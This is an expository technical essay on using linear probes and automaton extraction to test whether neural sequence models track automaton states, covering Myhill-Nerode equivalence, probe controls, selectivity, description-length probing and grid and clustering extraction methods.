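# Automaton extraction and linear probing as evidence of what state a model tracks

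## What it means to say that a model tracks a state

Linear probing and automaton extraction are two methods for finding out what a trained neural network stores about its input. They apply to sequence models, which read in order a string of symbols (such as words, chess moves or log-in attempts) and produce output as they read or at the end. The string often implies information that it doesn't give explicitly. For example, a log of password attempts implies whether the account is locked, and a list of chess moves implies where the pieces are.

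A model that answers questions about the account correctly can be said to track the account's state, in at least four different senses. Evidence for one sense may not be evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires an exact definition of state, and automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies abstract machines, has had one since the 1950s.

### States and the minimal automaton

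A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a simple machine with a memory. *Finite-State Machines* (Erickson, 2025) lists its five parts: a finite alphabet of input symbols, a finite set of states, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The machine reads a string from left to right and updates its state at each symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

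A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can recognise the strings of a and b that contain an even number of a's. It starts in Even, since zero is even, and Even is its only accepting state. Each a switches it to the other state, and each b leaves the state unchanged. On the string "abba", the machine moves from Even to Odd at the first a, stays in Odd for both b's, returns to Even at the last a, and accepts. However long the string is, the state records only whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. It doesn't record the string's length, the order of the letters or the number of b's, because none of these can affect whether the machine accepts, now or after more symbols.

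A state is everything about the input so far that matters for what comes later. Automata theory makes this precise by comparing prefixes, the strings a machine has read up to some point. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications* (Malkin, 2024) defines a distinguishing extension of two prefixes as a continuation that leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. Two prefixes share a state when they have no distinguishing extension. This relation is called the Myhill-Nerode equivalence.

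The prefixes "a" and "aba" contain one and two a's. Adding another a to each gives "aa", which the machine accepts, and "abaa", which it rejects, so the two prefixes belong to different states. The prefixes "a" and "ab" both contain one a. Any continuation adds the same number of a's to both, so the machine either accepts both resulting strings or rejects both, and the two prefixes share the state Odd.

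In this language, the verdict on a prefix is enough to identify the state, which is unusual. Suppose instead that an account locks after three wrong passwords in a row. The account is open after no wrong passwords and after one, and one more wrong password leaves it open in both cases. A continuation of two wrong passwords is needed to distinguish the prefixes, because it locks the account in the second case but not in the first. The definition therefore has to cover continuations of every length.

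Malkin builds the minimal automaton by making one state out of each class of equivalent prefixes. When the machine reads a symbol, it moves from the class of the current prefix to the class of that prefix with the symbol added. No DFA for the same language can have fewer states, because two prefixes with a distinguishing extension must lead to different states. The minimal automaton is also unique apart from the names of its states. For the even-a's language, it is the machine with states Even and Odd. Some languages have no finite automaton. Malkin's example is the set of strings with equally many 0s and 1s, which would need a separate state for each possible surplus of 0s.

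Many larger machines accept the same strings as the minimal one. Erickson starts with a fourteen-state machine that detects the substring "11", then reduces it to six states and finally to three without changing which strings it accepts. A machine that counts a's modulo four and accepts on remainders zero and two recognises the strings with an even number of a's, but it uses four states where two are enough. Even if a model classified every string correctly, that would not show whether it has two states inside, four, or nothing that resembles a state.

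### Where a model keeps what it has read

Neural networks compute a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each layer and each position in the string, but they have no list of states to inspect. How an activation can serve as memory depends on the architecture.

A recurrent network carries one vector forward. At each step it combines that vector with the next symbol and produces the vector for the next step, so anything it retains about the earlier input has to be in there. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, point out that such a network has the same five parts as a DFA, with a start vector in place of a start state and an update rule in place of the transition function. The difference is that its vectors range over a continuous space. A great many activations may correspond to the single state Odd, and nothing guarantees that they lie close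 together. (Papers on recurrent networks usually call the vector a "hidden state", which invites confusion with the states of an automaton.)

Some recent recurrent designs carry a matrix instead. In Gated DeltaNet, one of the architectures in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the update is

$$M_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) M_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

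where the network computes the vectors $k_t$ and $v_t$ and the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ at each step. The first term fades the old matrix and erases part of what it stores under the key $k_t$. The second writes the new value $v_t$ under that key. The principle is the one above, since the past reaches the future only through what the network carries along.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, the activations at all earlier positions remain available. Each later position can use them through attention, which takes a weighted average over the positions up to the current one. The transformer therefore doesn't have to keep a running parity. It could instead count the a's only when the parity is needed.

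Neither design makes state tracking easy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts tracking problems into four tiers of difficulty. Counting modulo two falls in the third, where each new value depends on the old one. In the paper's tests, current Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the two easier tiers well, but their performance on the two harder ones dropped sharply as sequences grew longer.

### Four claims in one phrase

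For some state S of an automaton, "the model tracks S" can mean any of the following:

- The model's behaviour fits a machine that has S among its states.
- S is decodable: an outside reader can recover it from the activations.
- The model's internal updates mirror the transitions into and out of S.
- The model's outputs depend on S, so that changing S inside the model changes what it does next.

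The claim about behaviour concerns only inputs and outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define it exactly for models that generate text. After any prefix, the continuations that the model can produce must be exactly those that the automaton allows from the corresponding state. They prove that a model meets this standard if and only if it is right about every next symbol. Being right about almost every next symbol is a far weaker condition, as their variant of Connect Four shows. Players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the state is the number of disks in each column. With a thousand rows, a generator that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states because columns are so rarely full. The test has to use continuations long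 enough to separate the states, for the same reason that the locked account needed two more passwords.

Even a perfect fit on the tested strings does not show how the model computes its answers. A model that has memorised the right answer for every string of up to ten symbols fits the even-a's machine on all of them without keeping a running parity that anyone could alter. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, accept this limit for their own behavioural experiments and write that identifying the internal states would require analysing the model's representations and their causal role.

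A claim that a state is decodable from a model's activations should specify which variable is decoded and where. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models short texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, takes them out or moves them. Each text ends with a question about one box. At the last word before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether a given object was in that box with an accuracy near 0.9, where guessing gives about 0.5. Probes for the location of each object across all the boxes stayed below 0.3, where guessing gives about 0.12. Both accuracies count only objects that the text mentions. So the contents of one box were decodable at that point but the full arrangement mostly was not, a difference that the claim "the model encodes the boxes" would obscure.

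A probe can read a variable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that variable to produce its output. For example, a probe may be able to read the parity of the number of a's from a network that only outputs the latest symbol, even though the output layer doesn't use the activations that encode the parity.

The claim about updates adds a condition on how decoded states follow one another. Write $h$ for the activation, $x$ for the next symbol, $g$ for the model's update, $\delta$ for the automaton's transition function and $f$ for the decoder. The condition, transition preservation, is

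$$f(g(h, x)) = \delta(f(h), x)$$

The equation means that decoding after the model reads a symbol gives the same state as decoding before it and then applying the automaton's transition. Michalenko and colleagues score this separately from decoding accuracy, and either score can be higher than the other. A decoder that always swaps Even and Odd is wrong at every step but still satisfies the equation, because an "a" still flips the decoded state and a "b" still leaves it unchanged. If a decoder is right 90 per cent of the time on long strings and its errors are isolated, each error breaks the transitions before and after it, so only about 80 per cent of transitions satisfy the equation. If the errors come in one long run, nearly all transitions satisfy it.

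When decoding is perfect at every step, the equation holds automatically along the tested strings, but in a transformer this doesn't prove that the model updates its record symbol by symbol. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a scheme in which each layer merges neighbouring stretches of input. Applied to the parity of eight symbols, the first layer would compute the parity of pairs, the second the parity of groups of four, and the third the parity of all eight. The right state then appears at every position in the top layer, although the model never computed any of these states from the one before it. Li and colleagues trained transformers to follow a sequence of reshuffles and found that they learned this scheme or a closely related one, with no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Tang and colleagues likewise conclude that their models collect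 the relevant facts in parallel at the last word, without updating the boxes as the text goes along.

A model can also update a state correctly without using it to compute its output. For example, a recurrent network may store two copies of the parity, flip both correctly at every a, and compute its answer from only one. A researcher who finds the other copy will see transitions that are always correct but affect no output.

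Whether the outputs depend on the state is a causal question, which observing the undisturbed model does not settle. Li and colleagues distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, using a probe to test whether information is decodable and interventions to test whether the model uses it. An intervention replaces or edits an activation during a run. Suppose that a recurrent network has read "ab", which puts the automaton in Odd. A researcher overwrites the network's activation with the one it computes after "aba", which belongs to Even, and then feeds in one more a. Without the overwrite, the network would have accepted, because the input contains two a's. If it uses the parity, it should now reject. The direction of the change matters because crude damage to a network also alters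 its outputs.

### A test for a named variable and a search for unnamed ones

In linear probing, the researcher chooses a variable, such as the parity of the a's or whether the account is locked, and labels many prefixes with its true value. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations at a given layer and position, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Success on new strings is evidence that the variable is decodable there. The method can require little compute, and it scales to large language models, for which nobody could write down the full automaton. However, it tests only the variables that somebody thought of. If a network counts a's modulo four, for example, a parity probe may succeed completely without revealing the finer count.

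Automaton extraction starts without a list of variables. It builds a finite automaton from the trained model by grouping activations, querying the model's outputs, or both, and records which state follows which on each symbol. Michalenko and colleagues trace the early work on recurrent networks to Giles and others in 1991. The result is a complete machine, so it can be run on new strings alongside the model. It also describes transitions, which a probe for a single variable does not. Extraction from the activations of the modulo-four counter could find all four states, but extraction from its outputs alone can recover at most the two states of the minimal automaton. In both cases the states are unnamed, and a person has to look at which prefixes lead to each one before calling any of them Odd.

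## Linear probes and the controls that give their accuracy a meaning

A linear probe's accuracy depends on the model, the chosen variable, the test strings, the amount of training data and how much the probe can learn by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from such findings. Most work on that question has tried to find the right baseline for the accuracy.

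### From a state variable to an accuracy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a recurrent network keeps the parity of the a's in its input. The researcher runs the two-state automaton on several thousand strings and writes down its state after every symbol, so that "abba" gets the labels Odd, Odd, Odd, Even. The frozen network then reads the same strings and produces an activation $h$ at each position, from which the probe predicts the label:

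$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per state, and $b$ has one number per state. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activation's entries, the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities, and the probe predicts the most probable state. Fitting changes only $A$ and $b$. With two states, a flat boundary divides the space of activations, with Even on one side and Odd on the other. If the variable is a number, a linear regression replaces the classifier. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for example, fits a separate least-squares regression to each coordinate of a simulated physical system.

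A probe needs to be tested on whole new sequences, not just on held-out positions in the training sequences, because activations from the same sequence resemble one another. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed language models while they reasoned in writing, and split the data by question so that no test activation came from a chain of reasoning that the probe had trained on. There are only 2,046 strings of one to ten a's and b's, so a random test set of strings this short will repeat many of the training strings unless the researcher removes the duplicates.

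Raw accuracy also misleads when one state is much more common than the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probes reinforcement-learning agents for the state of a hidden automaton and reports what it calls recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}$$

Here acc is the probe's accuracy on held-out data and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. If an account is open at 95 per cent of positions, a probe with 96 per cent accuracy has a recovery of only 0.2. The paper also runs the same probe on random play, because the state is easier to guess when an agent keeps the automaton within a few states.

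To train a linear probe, the researcher must choose the variable, its possible values, the correct label at every position, and the layer and position to read from, and must assume that a linear readout is enough. Any of these choices can determine the result. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) fits three families of probes to one Sudoku model. The 243 probes for the grid's larger substructures are nearly perfect from layer 4 to the last layer. The 81 probes for the contents of single cells level off slightly lower. The 729 probes for whether a digit is still a candidate in a cell do well in the middle layers, then deteriorate sharply at layer 8. A researcher who had tried only the candidate probes, and only at layer 8, would have concluded that the model represents the grid much less accurately.

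Researchers can avoid some of the guessing about which layer to probe by probing all of them. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) does this for transformers of about 25 million parameters, one of them trained on the board game Othello. It fits a linear probe to the embedding and to the output of each of the eight blocks, using about 1.2 million pairs of activation and simulator state. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) also fits separate probes, at positions 32, 64 and 100, but notes that their success does not establish that the same linear readout works across positions. If a network stored parity along a different direction at every position, its later layers would need a different rule at each position to read it.

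### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity and training data may learn the labelling itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn this way. They used part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that compute a vector for each word in its context.

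Their control task replaces the real tags with random ones. Each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type) gets one tag, drawn at random with the frequencies of the real tags, and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, since nothing in its training text determines them. A probe can reproduce them only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the word's tag. Accuracy on the control task has a ceiling, because the probe can only guess the tags of words that do not occur in its training data.

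Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorise the random tags for nearly the whole vocabulary.

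The larger probe's control accuracy of 92.8 per cent shows that it could have got most of the real tags by memorising words, since most English words nearly always take the same tag, but not that it did. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2 per cent while control accuracy fell to 80.6, so the extra capacity had contributed almost nothing to the real task. Dropout, then the most popular method for restraining probes, did not help, as selectivity fell slightly from 4.5 to 4.1. Even the linear probe memorises a lot, with a control accuracy of 71.2 per cent.

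Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results and those for a recurrent network with random weights that reads ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | One hidden layer, accuracy | One hidden layer, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
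| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. Its control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, is 71.2 per cent on layer 1 and 65.2 on layer 2. Words are therefore easier to recognise from layer 1, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses this when it predicts the real tags. Control accuracy is higher still on the untrained network, at 75.7 per cent. The probe's accuracy on the real tags there is within 0.3 points of its accuracy on layer 2, which alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing to that layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude from the difference in control accuracy that probes on layer 2 cannot rely on word identity as much and must be using something that the layer computes.

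### Controls for a variable that depends on history

Giving each word type a random label works as a control for part of speech because the word is the obvious shortcut to its tag. It is a poor control for state. The even-a's language has only two symbols, so the control task assigns one random label to a and one to b. A probe can learn this perfectly from any network that passes on the current symbol. If the two labels differ, control accuracy is 100 per cent and selectivity cannot rise above zero, however well the network tracks parity. The shortcut that the control measures also does not help with the real task. In random strings where a and b are equally likely, the current symbol gives no information about parity from the second position onwards.

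Probes can also use other shortcuts to predict the state, and the most common is position. Suppose the account that locks after three wrong passwords in a row then stays locked, and each attempt is wrong half the time. The account is locked in one log out of eight after three attempts, and in nearly four out of five after twenty. Over the first twenty positions, always guessing "open" is right 53 per cent of the time. Guessing "open" up to the ninth attempt and "locked" from the tenth on is right 71 per cent of the time, without any information about the passwords. A probe that extracted only the position from a network's activations could reach the same accuracy.

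Mehrafarin and Konstas faced this problem with a different label. They took activations from a model's written reasoning, inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled it by whether the answer came out right. That is not the state of an automaton, but success depended on how far along the chain an activation came from, so a probe could score well by inferring position. They built two controls against this:

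- One gives all activations at the same position a single random label. A probe can learn it only by working out the position.
- The other keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at each position. Every position keeps its exact rate of success, while the link to particular questions disappears.

The probes' score is the chance that a successful activation ranks above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. At layer 29 of LLaMA 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the probe scored 0.836 on the real labels, against 0.615 with random labels per position and 0.552 with labels shuffled within positions. Position explains at most a small part of this result. For Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about causal judgement, however, the probe scored only 0.524 on the real labels, below the control with random labels per position.

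Both controls also work when the labels are states. In the account example, a probe can still reach about 71 per cent accuracy when the labels are shuffled within each position, so 75 per cent on the real labels would be weak evidence and 99 per cent would be strong. But the controls don't rule out every shortcut. If the log ends with three wrong passwords, the account must be locked, so a network that remembers only the last three symbols gets many positions right without keeping any record of the lock.

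An input-only baseline controls for shortcuts of this kind. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to a description of the input, such as the last few symbols or the number of wrong passwords, and measures how much better the probe does on the activations. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* uses two such baselines. It probes a transformer for the number of times a prefix contains the symbol a, the number of times it contains the inverse of a, and the difference between the two. The first baseline reads only the embedding of the current symbol, before any transformer block has processed it. The second, more demanding baseline reads no activations and is given the true coordinates of the prefix (one of which is that difference) and the identity of the current symbol. The activations gave a more accurate linear readout of the raw counts than these coordinates did, so a probe for raw counts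 was picking up more than a by-product of the difference.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses a looser control. It trains a probe on the true physical state to predict shuffled targets, and expresses each model's error relative to that probe's error. Using the same reference value for every model makes the scores comparable. But the control probe's input does not include activations, so its error cannot show whether one network's activations make position or recent input easier to exploit than another's.

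The untrained-model control runs the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. It is needed because even a random recurrent network mixes each symbol into its vector, so different prefixes normally produce different activations. There are 1,024 strings of ten symbols, each a or b. If their activations lie in general position in a space of 1,023 or more dimensions, a linear probe can fit every possible two-way labelling of them, including parity. Perfect accuracy on the strings used for fitting is therefore no evidence that a wide network tracks the state. Accuracy on unseen strings is better evidence, but the relevant measure is how far the trained network's accuracy exceeds the untrained network's.

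How much training adds to a probe's accuracy varies a great deal. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained recurrent network nearly matched ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found a wide gap for GPT-2, an early transformer language model. A linear probe for part of speech scored 89.56 per cent on the trained model and 38.84 per cent on a randomly reset one. Always guessing the most frequent tag gives 12.58 per cent.

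Experiments by Li, Cotterell and Sachan also raised an objection to control tasks. Hewitt and Liang assumed that random labels measure the capacity of the probe alone, since no model could have learned them. If so, a probe's control accuracy should be about the same on any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a prompting method, which trains a prefix of vectors placed before the input and has GPT-2 itself give the label. When they replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones, control accuracy fell from 48.75 to 35.76 per cent for the linear probe, from 69.58 to 45.71 for the larger probe, and from 74.48 to 7.66 for prompting. Prompting was the worst of the three by selectivity on the trained model, but the best by how little it could learn from a random model.

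GPT-2's activations did not encode the random labels, but they encoded each word's identity in a form that made the labels easy to learn. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and so does selectivity. The same holds when probing for states. If a network encodes its position or recent symbols in an accessible form, the probe will score higher on a positional control even if it has no excess capacity. Low selectivity can therefore result from excess probe capacity or from information that is easy to read from the activations, and accuracy on the untrained model helps distinguish the two.

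### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining the probe at all. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy) can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode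 it. There is also no reason, on this view, to penalise probes that memorise well. Maximising selectivity does penalise them, because the best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation.

As Pimentel and colleagues note, this definition implies that if no two inputs give exactly the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the input does. This makes the question of how much information activations contain about a state nearly trivial. The prefix determines the state, so any activation that is unique to its prefix determines the state too. For example, the parity of a long random string is one bit of information, and a recurrent network with random weights normally retains all of it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would give insight into the language but none into the activations.

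Pimentel and colleagues therefore also measured the gain, which is the information in the activations minus the information in a simpler function of them, such as the word's identity. They tested BERT, a transformer language model, using vectors that ignore context as the simpler function. The gain for part of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages and always below 9 per cent. For grammatical relations between words, it was at most 12 per cent. Some estimates were negative, though the true gain cannot be. Each estimate is a difference between two imperfect probes, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error is small only when the two probes fit their tasks about equally well. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that research turn to how easily the information can be extracted, but they do not define a measure for this.

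*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) evaluates a probe by how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. A good probe shortens the message because the sender only has to correct its mistakes. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to convey it.

In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. With $K$ possible labels and batches that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

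$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the probe finds it early and the later batches cost little. If the probe has to memorise, it keeps paying for every new word. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two gave similar results.

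On ELMo's layer 1, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5 per cent accuracy for the real tags and 91.9 per cent for random tags. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, both far below the more than 5,000 kilobits that the labels would take without a probe. The accuracies therefore differ by less than six points, while the code lengths differ by more than a factor of five. On layer 2, the real tags took 103 kilobits, so description length favours layer 1, as accuracy does, whereas selectivity favours layer 2. This makes sense if words are easier to recognise in layer 1 and recognising them helps with tagging, because description length measures how little effort it takes to predict the labels from the activations, and word identity can legitimately contribute to that prediction.

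Description length is more informative about a state than mutual information is, because it can distinguish between two networks that both determine the parity. A probe needs few examples to learn parity from a network that has one direction for it, but a great many if the network merely keeps prefixes apart.

### Wide random maps

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, take the worry about untrained networks to its limit. Their argument starts from the theory of random features. Take an input $x$ and compute $d$ random nonlinear functions of it, with no training at all. A weighted sum of a few such functions can produce only a few shapes. As $d$ grows, weighted sums can approximate more and more functions, until almost any smooth target is within reach. More exactly, if the target $z$ belongs to the family of functions associated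 with the random map, then for every error $\epsilon$ and every failure probability $\delta$ there is a width beyond which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, some matrix $W$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W h(x) - z(x) \rVert^2 \le \epsilon$$

In a wide enough network, then, a successful linear probe may reflect only the width.

They tested this in a simulation where they knew the ground truth. Two numbers, drawn at random between −1 and 1, passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network whose width they varied. They left one version of the network at its random initial weights and trained the other to output the two numbers through a linear readout. At a width of about 100, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the random version, about as well as from the trained one. Beyond very small widths, probe accuracy no longer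 distinguished the trained network from the random one.

Turning the prediction round did separate them. The reverse test predicts the whole activation from the variable and records the share of the activation's variance that it explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - Wz(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \mathbb{E}h \rVert^2}$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting matrix and offset. The random network levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, the trained network scored 0.99 when its training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it did not, although the forward probe was perfect in both cases. The penalty matters because reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so penalising them pushes the variable into the directions where the activations vary most.

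The argument applies to states with some reservations. It covers smooth targets, and the parity of a long string is about as far from smooth as a target can be, since changing any single symbol flips it. A random map would have to be extremely wide to make that parity readable. A running count, or the fraction of wrong passwords so far, is much smoother and so much more susceptible to the problem. Kutluozen and colleagues also found that real networks were still some way from the limit, but the real models they tested were all vision models, not sequence models that track states. For DINOv3, an image model with activations of 768 numbers, a linear probe for the positions of figures in drawn scenes explained 88 per cent of the variance, compared with at most 66 per cent on random weights. The reverse scores were 0.18 and 0.02, respectively.

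For an automaton, the reverse test predicts each activation as the mean activation of its state, so the score is the share of the variance that lies between those means. A network can score low and still use the state. Suppose that one tenth of the variance lies along a direction that gives the parity exactly, and the rest reflects the latest symbol and the position. The forward probe is then perfect and the reverse score is 0.1, yet the output layer may read exactly that direction. A variable that accounts for most of the variance may also go unused. Kutluozen and colleagues claim only that a low score rules out activations that are mostly a linear function of the variable. On two standard sets of test images, trained models gave better decoding than random ones but lower reverse scores. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the test to work unchanged on language models, but have not tried it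 on them.

### When a probe fails

A probe that does no better than its controls shows that the variable is not linearly readable at that layer and position with that amount of training data. The variable may still be present in another form. For example, a network might store the number of a's as a single quantity $n$. This quantity determines the parity, but even and odd values alternate along a line, so no threshold puts 0 and 2 on one side and 1 on the other. A linear probe would recover the count exactly but fail to recover the parity.

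The information may also be spread over several positions. For one model that sees its environment through pixels, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* gives a nonlinear probe three consecutive activations at once, because each activation corresponds to a short stretch of video rather than a single moment. Networks also sometimes store more variables than they have dimensions, so the variables' directions overlap and interfere. Kutluozen and colleagues note that this arrangement, called superposition, can make a linear probe fail even though the activations are linear in the variables.

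So a failed probe rarely shows that a model's activations contain no information about a state, and by the argument of Pimentel and colleagues that is almost never the case. Fitting a nonlinear probe as well as a linear one, as *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* does, can reveal some of what the linear probe missed. For example, when Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence each word grammatically depends on, a probe restricted to products of two activations reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3. But the second probe scored higher still, 93.0, on the random version of the task, so its extra 3.3 points are weak evidence that ELMo encodes more than the simpler probe could recover.

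## How an automaton is extracted and what the extraction assumes

Automaton extraction methods fall into three families, which differ in when they assign two prefixes to the same state. Methods that partition the activations do so whenever both prefixes' activations lie in the same region of space. State merging requires the activations to be nearly parallel and the network to classify both prefixes the same way. Query learning requires the network to classify both prefixes the same way when they are followed by the same continuation, for every continuation tried.

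Researchers judge the result mainly by its fidelity, which is how often the automaton gives the same output as the network, whether or not the network is correct. Fidelity depends heavily on the test strings. Only 1.6 per cent of random strings of 20 brackets are balanced, so an automaton that rejects everything agrees with a perfect bracket checker on 98.4 per cent of them. The usual benchmark is the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two letters. They include the repetitions of "ab", the strings without "aaa", and the strings with an even number of each letter.

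### Dividing up the space of activations

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, credit Giles and colleagues (1992) with the first specific algorithm for extracting a DFA from a recurrent network. Omlin and Giles (1996) divided the space of activations with a grid. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the procedure, which comes down to these steps:

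1. Divide the range of each entry of the activation into $q$ equal intervals, so that every activation falls into one box of a grid.
2. Start from the box that contains the network's start vector. Feed the network each symbol in turn and record the box where the new activation lands.
3. Do the same from every new box until no more appear.
4. Mark each box as accepting or rejecting by the network's verdict on the first activation that reached it.
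5. Minimise the resulting automaton.

Suppose a network for the even-a's language has two units, one high when the number of a's is odd and the other high when the latest symbol was an a. With $q = 2$ the grid has four boxes, and the search reaches all of them, so the automaton has four states, one for each combination of parity and latest symbol. Minimisation merges the pairs that differ only in the latest symbol and leaves two states, Even and Odd.

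This method treats all activations in a box as one state and takes that state's transitions from the first activation it finds there. If another activation in the box moves to a different box on the same symbol, the automaton doesn't record that move. A finer grid reduces the problem, but dividing each of an activation's $d$ entries into $q$ intervals gives $q^d$ boxes. Omlin and Giles worked with 8 units, which makes 256 boxes at $q = 2$. The smallest networks that Weiss and colleagues tested had $2^{50}$ boxes. On their networks, the grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states. These partial automata agreed with the network on over 99 per cent of the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. Weiss and colleagues suspect that nearly every activation may have had its own box.

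Clustering places the regions where the activations lie. The usual algorithm, k-means, finds $k$ centres and assigns each activation to the nearest one. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used it as a baseline. They collected the activations after every prefix of a sample of strings, grouped them into 20 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. The start state is the cluster containing the activation at the beginning of the string. Majority votes among the activations in a cluster decide whether that state accepts and which state follows it on each symbol. This recovered the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages. For the seventh, the strings of the form b\*a\*b\*a\* (blocks of b's, a's, b's and a's in that order, any of which may be empty), it gave a one-state automaton that was right 57 per cent of the time.

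A majority vote makes the automaton deterministic even if activations in the same cluster move to different clusters on the same input. If 60 per cent of them move to one cluster on input *a* and 40 per cent to another, the automaton contains only the first transition. The share of activations in the minority measures how badly the clusters violate transition preservation, so it is worth reporting alongside fidelity.

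A probabilistic automaton keeps the minority transitions and records their frequencies. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, grouped the activations into four clusters and estimated the probability of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ as

$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of moves from } i \text{ to } j}{\text{number of moves out of } i}$$

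When the symbols gave strong evidence about the hidden state, automata extracted from trained transformers had a KL divergence of 0.114 from the true probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. Shuffling the cluster labels raised the divergence to 0.379. But untrained transformers scored 0.120, so training improved the match very little. With weaker evidence, trained transformers scored 0.221 and untrained ones 0.271. Automaton extraction therefore needs an untrained-model control as much as probing does.

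Weighted automata attach a number to each transition and score each string instead of accepting or rejecting it, which suits networks that output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues object that these automata often have so many parameters that they remain partly opaque.

### Merging the branches of a prefix tree

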